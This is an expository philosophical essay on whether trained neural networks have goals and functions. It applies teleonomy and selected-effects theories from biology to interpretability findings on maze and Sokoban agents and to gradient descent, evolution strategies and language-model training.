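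In another experiment, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in its internal values, which they called the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector often made the mouse act as if the cheese were hidden. In two of the mazes they illustrate, it affected the mouse's behaviour in the same way as removing the cheese from the picture. In a third it did not, so they treat "hiding the cheese" as a good approximation to what the subtraction does rather than a complete account.

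These results show that the channels help cause the mouse's movements and that other parts of the network use them to choose a direction. In this respect the network is more like the controller with a stored number than like the table. But the channels contain the location of the cheese in the current maze, which the network works out afresh from each picture. Changing them is like showing the homing missile a decoy, which changes its course but not its goal. The tendency to approach whatever the channels mark comes from the weights, and the experiment did not change it. The mouse's trips to the empty corner also suggest that cheese is only one of the ends the weights lead to.

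### Plans in a Sokoban player

A plan is a better candidate for something that specifies an end in advance. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The agent, called DRC, is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of how the game works nor a procedure for searching through possible moves. It has a memory, and its standard version runs three layers three times before each move.

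The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that take the agent's internal values as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the route the agent will take.

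A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the internal values to correspond to a different plan, and found that this affected what the agent did. The way the agent formed plans resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares at the same time. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent became able to play better when given extra time to compute before moving.

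This is closer than the maze result to what Mayr described. The plan exists before the moves and helps to cause them, and the agent can revise it as it computes. The backward part of the search is especially relevant because it starts from the squares where the boxes have to end up. Even so, the agent makes each plan during play, and a plan is a route rather than a goal. If someone substitutes a worse route to the same marked squares, the agent's goal stays the same.

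### Changing the end itself

Whether these networks are teleonomic depends on how strictly we take Mayr's definition. If any prearranged structure that leads to an end is a program, as the example of the loaded die suggests, then both networks and the table qualify. We can reach this verdict without experiments on their internal workings, but we learn very little from it.

If the program has to specify the end, researchers would need to find the part that specifies it and change that part without giving the network false information about its surroundings. In a maze containing both cheese and a gem, for example, they might change whatever makes the mouse choose the cheese. The mouse should then go to the gem wherever it is, from different starting points and around new obstacles, while still perceiving both objects correctly. In Sokoban, a comparable change would make the agent treat a different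 kind of square as the place for boxes, and the agent should then form new plans for levels the researchers had not used to find the change. If they instead had to alter the agent's response to each position separately, as with the table, that would be evidence of a disposition without an encoded goal.

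## Functions as effects that were selected

Mayr thought that a program's origin made no difference to whether it was teleonomic. On the theory of selected effects, by contrast, a trait's function depends on its history, because the function is the effect that led natural selection to favour earlier instances of the trait. The theory developed from a short formula that did not mention selection.

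### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from their having hearts. Thumping also results from having hearts, but animals do not have hearts because hearts thump. Wright's formula therefore distinguishes functions from accidents, and under it, stating a thing's function explains why the thing exists. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged that much of the literature in the twenty years after Wright refined his idea, although several of the philosophers involved denied doing so.

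Boorse's *Wright on functions* (1976) gives a counterexample to Wright's formula. A scientist connects a hose to a supply of poisonous gas, and the hose springs a leak. The gas knocks him out before he can mend the leak. The leak releases gas, and it is still there because it does, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but releasing gas is not the leak's function. The formula fails because a thing's effects can keep it in existence in many ways, including by disabling the person who would have removed it.

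### The restriction to selection

The philosophers Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, who did most to develop the theory, ruled out such cases by specifying the history that a function requires. Neander, whose best-known papers on the subject appeared in 1991, held that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured traits of its type. The leak has no function because it does not descend from earlier leaks that spread because they released gas.

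Millikan gave a broader definition in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) summarises the definition, under which a thing can acquire a "proper function" in two ways. The first is by being a copy of earlier things that performed the function, partly because of features it shares with them, and by existing because they performed it. This covers hearts and instincts, as well as words and customs. The second is by deriving its function from whatever produced it. For example, a cuttlefish on an unfamiliar seabed might make a skin pattern that no cuttlefish has made before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because that is the function of the system that makes the patterns.

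Millikan denied that her account of function overlaps with Wright's at all. When Wright said that a thing is there "because it does Z", he did not mean "because things like it did Z in the past", and Millikan complained that he never explained how a present fact could cause the thing to be there now. In her own account, "because" refers only to past causes.

### Back to the heart

On this theory, animals have hearts now because selection favoured ancestral hearts for pumping. Such selection explains how common a trait is. It can explain why zebras have stripes, for example, which probably deter biting flies, but Garson doubts that it can explain why any one zebra has them, since that depends on the animal's own genes and development. A trait can have a function even if few members of a species have it. About 1 per cent of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, and Garson holds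 that their unusual features have functions.

On this theory, the heart's function is the effect that made the difference to reproduction, and its other effects are accidental. Early hearts pumped, thumped and were red, and animals inherited all three features together. A silent, pale heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as fast, while a red, noisy one that did not pump would not have spread at all. In terms the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced in 1984, there was selection *for* pumping but only selection *of* redness.

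The account explains malfunction by separating a trait's function from its ability to perform that function. According to Garson, the trait's history determines its function, and its present condition determines whether it can perform it. A heart too diseased to pump is malfunctioning because it descends from hearts that pumped and so still has the function of pumping. A rib that does not filter blood is not malfunctioning, because selection never favoured ribs for filtering.

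Millikan thought that accounts based only on what things do now could not explain malfunction. Boorse's standard was what is typical for a type of part, but Millikan points out that attracting a mate might be the function of mating displays even if most of them fail to do it. Appealing to what a thing would do in normal conditions does not help, because we still have to say which conditions are normal. A mouse will run from a cat, but not underwater or without oxygen. If normal conditions are the ones most mice are in, then throwing all mice but one into outer space would change what is normal for the mouse left behind. Millikan argues that we have to specify the relevant conditions by referring to those in which running away helped mice survive in the past.

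Paul Davies objected in 2001 that the theory cannot allow for malfunction either. If a heart is by definition something that can do what selection favoured hearts for, then something that cannot pump is not a heart, so it cannot be a malfunctioning one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ema Sullivan-Bissett's answer, which is to classify traits partly by their structure. Classifying them by descent would also work, since a diseased heart descends from the same ancestral hearts as a healthy one.

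### Vestiges, new uses and by-products

In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. Ostriches descend from birds that flew, so if selection at any time in the past were enough to give a trait its function, the function of their wings would still be flight, and every ostrich's wings would be malfunctioning. On Godfrey-Smith's account, ostrich wings no longer have the function of flight, but they may have the functions of balance and display, for which ostriches now use them.

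This raises the question of how recent the selection has to be. Paul Griffiths suggested a period long enough for the trait to have begun to regress if it had contributed nothing to fitness, so the period will differ between traits and species. Ron Amundson and George Lauder objected that we usually can't find out how selection acted on animals known only from fossils. This makes functions hard to discover, but it doesn't show that they depend on something other than selection. It does count against the theory as a description of how palaeontologists use the word "function".

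The recent-history version also handles exaptation, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba's 1982 term for the use of a feature in a role it was not originally selected for. Feathers may have spread because they kept dinosaurs warm or helped them attract mates. Helping an animal glide was at first a lucky accident, and flight became a function of feathers only once selection began to maintain or reshape them because they helped with flying. Down feathers, which do little for flight, could keep the function of insulation.

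By-products have no function unless selection starts to favour them for something they do. For example, some changes in DNA do not alter the gene's protein and spread only because they sit in a useful gene. People also inherit differences in ear shape that have no noticeable effect on hearing or reproduction. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, argue that "bare" versions of the theory cannot distinguish such traits from functional ones, since parents pass both on. These versions require only that a trait be a copy of earlier traits with the same effect. The objection does not work against versions that require selection for the effect.

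They also ask whether all wisdom teeth, including the impacted ones that about a quarter of people have, would have proper functions and none would be dysfunctional. But a tooth can have a function without performing it. If selection has recently maintained wisdom teeth for chewing, an impacted one has that function and fails to perform it. If selection has not, wisdom teeth are vestigial, and an impacted one is harmful but not malfunctioning.

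### Functions without reproduction

Neander and Millikan tied functions to things that reproduce or make copies. Garson thinks this restriction is arbitrary. A developing brain makes more synapses, the connections between neurons, than it will keep. Synapses compete, and those that tend to fire in synchrony survive while others disappear. A synapse has no offspring, but it can outlast its neighbours because of what it does. Similarly, a baby may replace a soft cry with a piercing one after learning that the piercing cry brings its father sooner. Garson calls this differential retention, and argues that it creates functions just as differential reproduction does. In both cases, a past effect explains why something is still there and sets a standard that the thing can fail to meet.

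The theory then seems to give functions to rocks. On a beach, soft rocks wear away sooner than hard ones, so hardness explains why the remaining rocks are there. But nobody thinks that a rock malfunctions when it erodes. Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. One rock's erosion makes no difference to another's. Neander offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks in which the waves grind the hard ones against the soft. Garson then added that the members of a population must each interact with many others, not just their immediate neighbours. In reply, Peter Schulte described rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Brandon Conley described rocks in a rock tumbler.

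Schulte also proposed a solution, which was to require competition. One individual competes with another if it lowers the other's chances by doing what improves its own, as when the faster of two hungry mice gets the food. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and wears itself away in the process. Garson accepted the main idea but thought the definition too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms others that drink there, but it is not thereby competing with them. He also saw no reason to exclude cooperation, since animals may help one another reach the water. His amended theory has two parts:

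- A function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population.
- A population is a collection of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing, and do so because each one's use of some common resources affects the others' ability to use those same resources.

The rocks fail this condition because they do not use a common resource. Neurons meet it when they compete for a limited supply of growth factors. The baby's cries are a less clear case. They may compete for the baby's breath and time, since it cannot make two cries at once, but this stretches the idea of individuals using a resource.

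The condition may also let in some unwanted cases. Critics of the traditional theory had already described non-living things that multiply selectively, such as clay crystals and ball bearings in a machine that copies them when they fall into its gaps, which smooth bearings do more often than rough ones. Garson hoped that a condition on populations would help exclude these too. But crystals growing in the same solution use up the same dissolved minerals, and bearings compete for gaps if each gap can hold only one at a time.

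Pierrick Bourrat objected that the condition is arbitrary, because biologists define populations in several ways. He cited Lewontin's example of two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Lewontin counted this as natural selection, but the strains do not form a population in Garson's sense. Garson replied that functions should not depend on anyone's choices. If a population were just the animals within some boundary, such as the wolves of Idaho, its extent would depend on where an investigator drew the line, but interactions between animals do not depend on that choice. This is a reason to prefer interactions to arbitrary boundaries, but it does not show why Lewontin's bacteria should be left out, since the difference in their growth rates does not depend on anyone's choices either.

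Conley would keep the traditional theory and treat the functions of synapses as derived, in Millikan's sense, from the mechanism that produces and prunes them. The two approaches can give different results. For example, a drug habit might persist because it stimulates the brain's reward system, which was selected for pursuing food and sex. On Garson's theory, the system could acquire a function of pursuing the drug that conflicts with its evolved one. Harriet Fagerberg thinks such conflicts count against the theory. Garson accepts them, and notes that the traditional theory allows them too, because selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals.

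### Harvey, new mutations and Swampman

William Harvey identified the heart's function in the early seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Wright, Boorse and Nagel thought this showed that "function" does not mean "selected effect". Millikan agrees that people don't mean this by the word, but says she is offering a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H₂O. People could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry. Neander answers that she is analysing the concept that biologists use now, not the one Harvey used.

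García-Valdecasas and Deacon report another version of the objection, according to which Harvey was merely lucky that the heart's present effect matched the effect selection had favoured. But the match was not luck if organs as complex and useful as hearts always have a history of selection. Millikan compares the present abilities of such organs to the red of litmus paper, which is good evidence of acidity but is not acidity itself.

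New traits are harder to explain away. Dong and Piccinini's bacterium benefits from digesting a new sugar as soon as the mutation appears, but on the theory of selected effects, digestion is not yet the mutation's function. A defender can reply that the benefit does not yet explain why any bacterium has the mutation. Suppose that one bacterium in a million has it at first, and that in each generation the mutants leave 1.1 descendants for every one that the others leave. The ratio of mutants to others after *n* generations is then

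1.1ⁿ / 1,000,000

After ten generations there are about 2.6 mutants for every million others, and after 145 the two groups are about equal. By then, digesting the sugar explains nearly all of the mutation's frequency, whereas at the start it explained none. The calculation doesn't give an exact moment when the function begins, but this kind of vagueness is common. It is still counterintuitive that the first mutant's digestion had no function, since it was as useful to that mutant as its descendants' digestion was to them. People who use "function" to mean present usefulness will not accept the reply.

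The same disagreement is sharper in the case of Swampman, Donald Davidson's 1987 name for a chance replica of a person. In Millikan's version, scattered molecules come together by accident to form an exact double of you. Its chest contains something that pumps blood, but this has no function, because it is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function produced it. The double's scratching of an itch has no function either. Accounts that look only at present organisation or abilities would give the double's parts the same functions as yours.

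Millikan compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to deceive people. She argues that nothing so complex has ever appeared without a suitable history, and that imaginary cases are a poor test of a theoretical definition. This reply is consistent, but it implies that nothing would have malfunctioned if the double's heart stopped, because the double's parts are not subject to any standard. That is hard to accept, since a doctor would find the same damage as in an ordinary patient and would want to repair it in the same way.

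### Traits that succeed only while rare

In 2022 Joshua Christie and colleagues argued that philosophers had relied on too simple a picture of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed to frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait may be helpful or harmful depending on how common it is, and to cases in which traits and the environments that select them evolve together. They allowed that selected effects may explain some simple cases, but thought complicated cases were too widespread for the theory to be of much general use.

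Suppose that individuals with a certain trait leave 1.2 − 0.4*p* offspring for every one that others leave, where *p* is the share of the population with the trait. When a quarter of the population has the trait, the figure is 1.1 and the trait spreads. When three quarters have it, the figure is 0.9 and the trait declines. At one half, the figure is 1, so individuals with the trait do no better than the rest. Explaining why half the population has the trait therefore requires mentioning both its benefit and the reason it is harmful when common.

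Okasha replied that the problem may be less serious if evolution usually leads to a stable equilibrium. In the example, if the trait's share fell to 40 per cent, selection would raise it again, so the benefit helps to explain why the trait does not disappear. The reply is weaker where frequencies keep cycling. Garson answered that Christie and colleagues had mistaken what statements of function are meant to explain, and that, given the long debate about how a trait's effect could explain its presence, it is often necessary to mention a recent or partial contribution to fitness even if the full history is more complicated. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim more modest, since a function is now only part of the reason a trait persists.

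### Whether selection presupposes functions

García-Valdecasas and Deacon also make an objection that applies to every version of the theory, including Garson's. They regard natural selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others but does no physical work. Organisms do that work by staying alive and producing more offspring than will survive, and brains do it by making more synapses than they will keep. A heart has to pump before selection can favour it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon conclude that functions cause selection rather than result from it. They also conclude that the theory leads to a regress, because it explains a heart's function by the success of earlier hearts, which succeeded only because they were already functioning.

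García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right that selection cannot favour pumping until something pumps. But the regress follows only if the earlier pumping had to be a function. A selected-effect theorist can say that the first pumping was just an effect that happened to be useful, and that it became a function when selection spread or maintained hearts because of it. The history then starts with an ordinary cause. García-Valdecasas and Deacon would still object that the first useful heart had no function, but this is the same as the objection about new mutations.

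Their other example is the simple eyes that, on Darwin's account, came before image-forming eyes. These simple eyes were useful, but better eyes eventually replaced them. The theory can give the simple eyes functions too, as long as they had earlier spread at the expense of even simpler ones.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead define a part's function as the work it does, moment to moment, to keep an organism from breaking down. This definition explains more about how the heart keeps an animal alive, but by itself it does not explain why animals have hearts.

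## Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

On the theory of selected effects, a part of a trained network has a function only if something in its history counts as selection. Training looks like a good candidate because it changes a network gradually according to how well it performs. But gradient descent and natural selection make changes differently, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters for functions.

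### How each process takes a step

A herd's average speed can rise even if no individual deer gets faster, because fast and slow deer live at the same time and breed at different rates. Gradient descent usually works on a single set of weights, and the new values overwrite the old. The gradient describes how slightly different networks would perform, but those networks never exist.

Of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, only inheritance has a clear counterpart in gradient descent. Each step makes new weights by adding a small correction to the old ones, so most of their values carry over with little change. There are no coexisting variants that could reproduce at different rates.

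Gradient descent keeps the new weights even if they are worse than the old ones, which counts against the possible reply that the two sets are rivals and training keeps the better one. With the earlier loss (θ − 3)², if the weight is 1 and the learning rate is 1.1, which is too large, the step moves the weight to 5.4 and raises the loss from 4 to 5.76. The next step still starts from 5.4.

Another, less important difference is that mutations arise whether or not they would help, while gradient descent calculates a helpful direction in advance. A breeder who could produce useful mutations on purpose would still be practising selection if she chose which animals to breed from, a step that has no equivalent in gradient descent.

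### One weight changed in two ways

The two processes are nevertheless similar mathematically. In 1970 George Price published an equation for the change in the average value of a trait. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank has used it to compare natural selection with machine learning. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

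Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

- θ is the value of the trait in one variant, and Δθ̄ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next.
- w is a variant's relative fitness, meaning its growth in numbers divided by the average growth. (It is not a network weight.)
- Cov(w, θ) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if variants with higher values tend to leave more copies. This term gives the change due to selection.
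- E(wΔθ) is the average change within variants as they pass the trait on, for example through mutation, with fitter variants counting for more.

Frank rewrites the selection term as the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness plotted against the trait. Selection therefore moves the trait's average further if the trait varies more across the population or if fitness rises more steeply with the trait.

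Now suppose the trait is a network weight θ with the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 1 the gradient is −4, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.4, to 1.4. The selection case starts with three equally common variants at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Each leaves copies in proportion to exp(−loss), so a lower loss means higher fitness.

| Weight | Loss | exp(−loss) | Relative fitness | Share of next generation |
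|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.41 | 0.0122 | 0.63 | 21.1% |
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 0.0183 | 0.96 | 31.8% |
| 1.1 | 3.61 | 0.0271 | 1.41 | 47.0% |

The average weight rises from 1 to about 1.026. The variance of the three weights is about 0.0067, and multiplying it by 4, the steepness of the loss at θ = 1, gives 0.027. The two figures differ slightly because fitness does not rise in a straight line between the variants. If the weights are 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 instead, the figures agree to within 0.1 per cent.

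Both processes therefore move the weight by the slope multiplied by another number, which is the learning rate in gradient descent and the variance in selection. With many weights, the slope becomes a list of slopes and the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances. Frank's general formula is

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where f is the list of slopes, M rescales them, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In basic gradient descent, M is simply the learning rate for every weight. Frank also fits Newton's method, Bayesian updating and Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, into this formula.

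*Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that biologists already had an equation of this form. In the 1970s Russell Lande described the change in a population's average traits as the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness, multiplied by a matrix of genetic variances and covariances. The paper also describes a class of evolutionary algorithms, based on a population-genetics model, that in a mathematical limit becomes equivalent to gradient descent with noisy batches.

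### What the match leaves open

Frank calls his law a notational way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. *Direct From Darwin* similarly calls the Price equation tautological. The equation holds for any change in an average, so the fact that gradient descent obeys it does not show that gradient descent works by selection.

Applying the equation directly to the gradient step gives the opposite impression. The step has only one variant, so its relative fitness is 1 and the covariance is zero. The whole change of 0.4 falls in the second term, where a biologist would put mutation. In the example with three variants, the whole change falls in the selection term.

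Frank gets from selection to gradient descent by imagining a population that becomes more and more concentrated around a single value. The fitted slope then becomes an ordinary gradient, but the variance shrinks towards zero, so something else, such as a learning rate, has to replace it. He acknowledges this replacement and argues that the mathematics is the same whether a population or something else determines M. That is true, but a theory of selected effects depends on what determines M. The variance reflects variants that existed and did better or worse than one another, whereas an engineer chooses the learning rate.

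The processes can also produce different results. Without mutation, selection among the three variants can never raise the average above 1.1, while gradient descent reaches about 2.79 after ten steps. If a second weight had the same value in every variant, selection could not change it, even if a change would help. Frank makes the same point about populations that lack variation in a useful direction. He also notes that strong selection uses up variation, which slows further change until mutation or another process restores it.

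### Evolution strategies

Some training methods do use a population. Engineers use evolution strategies when they cannot calculate a gradient and can only evaluate a setting by trying it. Frank describes a popular version called CMA-ES, which tries random settings around a current target, ranks them by performance, and moves the target towards the best of them. It also adjusts how widely it spreads trials in each direction, which stops the variation from running out.

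A simplified version would try 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, take their fitness-weighted average of 1.026 as the new target, and spread the next trials around that. The variants coexist, and the better ones have more influence on the next trials. Each trial gains influence at the expense of the others, because their shares must add up to 1. But the method does not copy any of the trials, and the new target has a value that none of them had. It is like the offspring of a whole population, with each parent's traits weighted by its success.

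This seems close enough to selection for a selected-effect theorist to accept. The target is at 1.026 because the trials with higher values did better, so a past effect explains the present value. But as the trials get closer together, an evolution strategy's direction approaches that of gradient descent. Two networks could go through almost the same series of weights, and only the one trained using actual trials would have functions. Someone who requires selection has to accept this result or explain why calculating what a trial would have shown is as good as running it.

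### Learning from feedback

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question while asking whether language models represent the world. On one family of theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function, and having a function also makes it possible for the state to be wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) gives the example of neurons that evolved to detect edges and that misrepresent the visual scene if they fire when there is no edge. If training cannot give a network's states functions, these theories imply that those states cannot misrepresent anything.

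Nicholas Shea argued in 2018 that learning can give rise to functions, as natural selection does in older theories. Suppose an animal's behaviour produces a certain outcome, and feedback on that outcome makes the animal more disposed to produce it again. The outcome has then helped to stabilise the disposition, and producing it can be a function. As with selected effects, past events explain why the disposition exists and provide a standard for judging later behaviour. Shea's account does not require competing variants, so the error a network makes on each batch of training examples seems to be the right kind of feedback.

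Coelho Mollo and Millière use this idea, though cautiously in their 2023 version. They say it is widely accepted that language models go through something like learning, but less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that models may be selected at least as much as other artefacts, since designers make many choices in building them, and that learning may be enough without selection. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that, in the 2025 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training itself as a form of selection through learning.

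Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training to artificial selection. They hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss during training. The comparison would fit a developer who trains ten networks and keeps the best one, as a breeder keeps the best dogs, but it fits gradient descent on a single network less well. "Role in minimising the loss" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the weights helped to produce a low loss, or that they have their present values because those values lowered it. Only the second reading explains why the weights have those values.

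Defenders of the view that gradient descent is a kind of selection can also appeal to fine-tuning on people's ratings of a model's answers. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that fine-tuning can select internal states for contributing to truthful answers, which makes truth a standard for those states. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that the suitability of the model's answers helped cause its present dispositions, through the people who rated those answers, and so is not a mere side effect.

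Reinforcement learning is also more like selection than pretraining is, because it rewards answers that the network itself produced. In pretraining, the text supplies the right token whether or not the network would have produced it. The answers in reinforcement learning compete, since their probabilities must add up to 1. If one answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the others share 0.7 instead of 0.8. Reinforcement learning is therefore closer than pretraining to Garson's example of the baby that learns which cry brings its father. But the variants are ways of responding, so the functions belong primarily to these responses and only indirectly to the weights behind them.

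### Whether there has to be a population

Garson's theory seems to exclude ordinary gradient descent, because it requires a population whose members draw on the same resources. A single network is not a population, and its earlier weights no longer exist to compete with its later ones.

A defender could look for the population inside the network, as Garson did with synapses in the brain. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose the rule is

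θ ← θ − 0.1 × gradient − 0.01θ

If weight decay shrinks every weight by 1 per cent at each step, a weight that starts at 1 and has no effect on the loss falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. A weight with the loss (θ − 3)² settles at about 2.86, because the gradient keeps replacing what the decay removes. This second weight stays large because of its effect on the loss.

Such weights can also compete. If the loss is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)² and both weights start at the same value, each settles at about 1.46. Either would have kept nearly twice that size alone, but together each leaves the other less error to correct. Treating the remaining error as a shared resource is a stretch, though perhaps no more than saying that a baby's cries compete for its breath. On this reading, Garson's theory could give functions to parts of some networks, depending on the details of training, since without decay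 the useless weight would stay where it was.

Trained networks more easily count as having functions on Millikan's theory. Engineers keep copying and reusing gradient descent because it lowers losses, so on her definition lowering losses is a proper function of the training program. The weights that the program produces could then derive a function from it, as a cuttlefish's new skin pattern derives one from the system that produces it. Gradient descent need not itself be selection, because the selection happened earlier, among training methods. However, the derived function belongs most clearly to the weights as a whole, and attributing one to a single neuron would take further argument.

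Theories like Neander's, which tie functions to natural selection, exclude networks trained only by gradient descent. Garson's excludes them as wholes but may include some of their parts or responses. Millikan's and Shea's include them, for different reasons. Shea's fits more naturally because it refers to what happened to the particular network, while Millikan's relies on the history of a tool. But on Shea's theory, feedback that stabilises a disposition is enough to create a function, so it doesn't matter whether gradient descent is also a kind of selection.

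### Selected for what?

Other critics focus on what training selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current language models have trouble meeting the selection-history requirement. It concludes that the internal features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers. This challenges the claim that the features represent the world. But if they represent word statistics because of their history, training has still given them a function, though a less impressive one.

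In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) grants that training involves genuine selection but contrasts it with the selection that shaped frogs. The paper responds to the 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, despite the earlier date of its journal issue. A frog whose detectors mistake shadows for flies goes hungry, so the frog's own needs and contact with flies set the standard. He argues that a language model is selected for producing adequate language, and that only the people who wrote the text and rated the answers have any contact with the world. He imagines settlers taking a language model to Mars. They soon change how they use "outside", because going outside can kill them, but the model may keep recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

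The example illustrates well how a model can depend on out-of-date text. It does not show that the model lacks functions, since evolved traits also keep working in ways that suited an earlier environment. The model can also have functions even though other people's needs set the standard. Farmers bred sheepdogs for the farmers' own purposes, and on the theory of selected effects the dogs' herding instincts still have the function of controlling sheep. Cojocariu could answer that sheepdogs deal with sheep, whereas a language model deals only with text. That is a reason to doubt that the model's functions concern the world beyond text, and he set out to deny that they do.

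### Weights that training left alone

Some weights never change during training. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. If the sum is negative for every training example, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is always zero, and without weight decay they keep their random starting values. Both sides should agree that these weights have no function. If an unusual input later activates the unit and this improves the answer, the improvement is an accident.

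A random feature that is useful from the start is a harder case. Suppose that a unit in the first layer happens to respond to vertical edges, and the later layers come to rely on it. If the developers froze the first layer so that training could not change it, the unit's weights are not there because of what they do. The later weights may have the function of using the unit's output, but that does not give the unit a function, just as birds can evolve to steer by the stars without the stars having the function of guiding them. Under Goldstein and Levinstein's definition, the unit would have a function if having a role in minimising the loss just means contributing to a low loss.

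If the first layer was not frozen, the answer may depend on noise. Training on small batches keeps nudging weights away from good values and then bringing them back, so it maintains a useful feature even if it did not create it. This is like Godfrey-Smith's view that recent selection can give a trait a function whatever its origin. If the gradient had been exactly zero throughout, training would have corrected any change, but there were no changes to correct. On a theory based on actual history, the unit would then have no function, even though it does the same thing as one that was maintained. This is strange, but a similar problem arises in biology when a useful trait has not varied recently, since selection has had no alternatives to remove.

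### The same weights with different histories

Engineers can also arrive at identical weights by different methods. Imagine several copies of a network whose only weight is 3. One reached that value by gradient descent on the task, to a close enough approximation that the stored numbers are the same. The others got there in other ways:

- Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. The feedback concerned how well the network matched its teacher, so on Shea's account its most obvious function is to match the teacher. It could have the function of doing the original task as well, if the teacher's success at the task is part of why its outputs were worth matching.
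- Merging combines the weights of trained networks, for example by averaging 2.5 and 3.5. The merged network has a loss of zero, while each of the originals had a loss of 0.25. No feedback ever acted on the value 3, and the improvement comes from two errors cancelling out.
- An engineer might simply write the number 3 into the file. The weight then has a function in the way that a camera's shutter does, because of what its maker intended, but it has no history of selection or learning.

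A starting value that happened to be 3 by chance would be the equivalent of Swampman, and on a historical theory it would have no function. Yet a user could not tell these networks apart. If a fault in the file changed the 3 to a 2, the change would be a malfunction on that theory in the network trained on the task, but not in the one that started with a 3 by chance.

How much this counts against historical theories depends on what we use statements of function for. The networks' weights have different causes, so a theory meant to explain why a part is there should distinguish between the networks. But an engineer who wants to know how a network works, or what will happen if a part fails, can learn that from the weights and inputs without knowing where the weights came from.

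A network's history is easier to study than an animal's. As Beckmann and Queloz note, researchers can measure and replicate a language model's training precisely. Developers who have saved the earlier weights and the data could restart training from a point before a feature appeared and change the loss function so that the feature's suspected effect no longer lowers the loss. If the feature still appears, that effect probably does not explain why. Biologists can rarely rerun evolution like this. But someone who has only the finished weights cannot do the experiment and, on a historical theory of function, may be unable to tell what the network's parts are for.

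## Which effect was selected when several coincide

Even a complete record of a network's training may not be enough to determine what its parts are for. If two effects of a trait always occur together, both are present whenever the trait succeeds, and a theory of selected effects needs a way to identify which one is the function.

### Size, colour and causes

Sober explained his distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* with a child's toy. The toy is a closed tube divided by screens whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. It contains balls of different sizes, and balls of the same size have the same colour. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are green, fall to the bottom. This is selection *for* smallness, because size determines which balls fall through, and it is selection *of* green balls only because the smallest balls are green.

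The difference is that a ball's size, not its colour, causes it to reach the bottom. A small ball painted red would still get there, and a large ball painted green would not. This is true even if nobody ever paints one, so size and colour can have different effects even if they go together in every actual ball.

### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that passes its eyes. Usually this is a fly, which the frog eats. Selection may have favoured the frog's detector for finding flies, for finding food, or for finding small, dark, moving things. Philosophers who think a signal's meaning depends on functions need to know which, because the answer determines whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a moving pellet.

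The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot single out one effect when several coincide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, he assumed for simplicity that flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide where frogs live. Snapping at one is then as useful as snapping at the other. We could say that the function of the frog's detector is to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things, but what its signal means should not depend on which description we choose.

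The standard reply appeals to Sober's distinction. Two properties that always coincide may still differ in whether they helped to cause a trait's success. Fodor answered in 1996 that some properties, such as having three sides and having three angles, cannot occur separately even in principle. But if two such properties have the same causal powers, they are arguably one property under two descriptions. If their causal powers differ, there can be selection for one and not the other.

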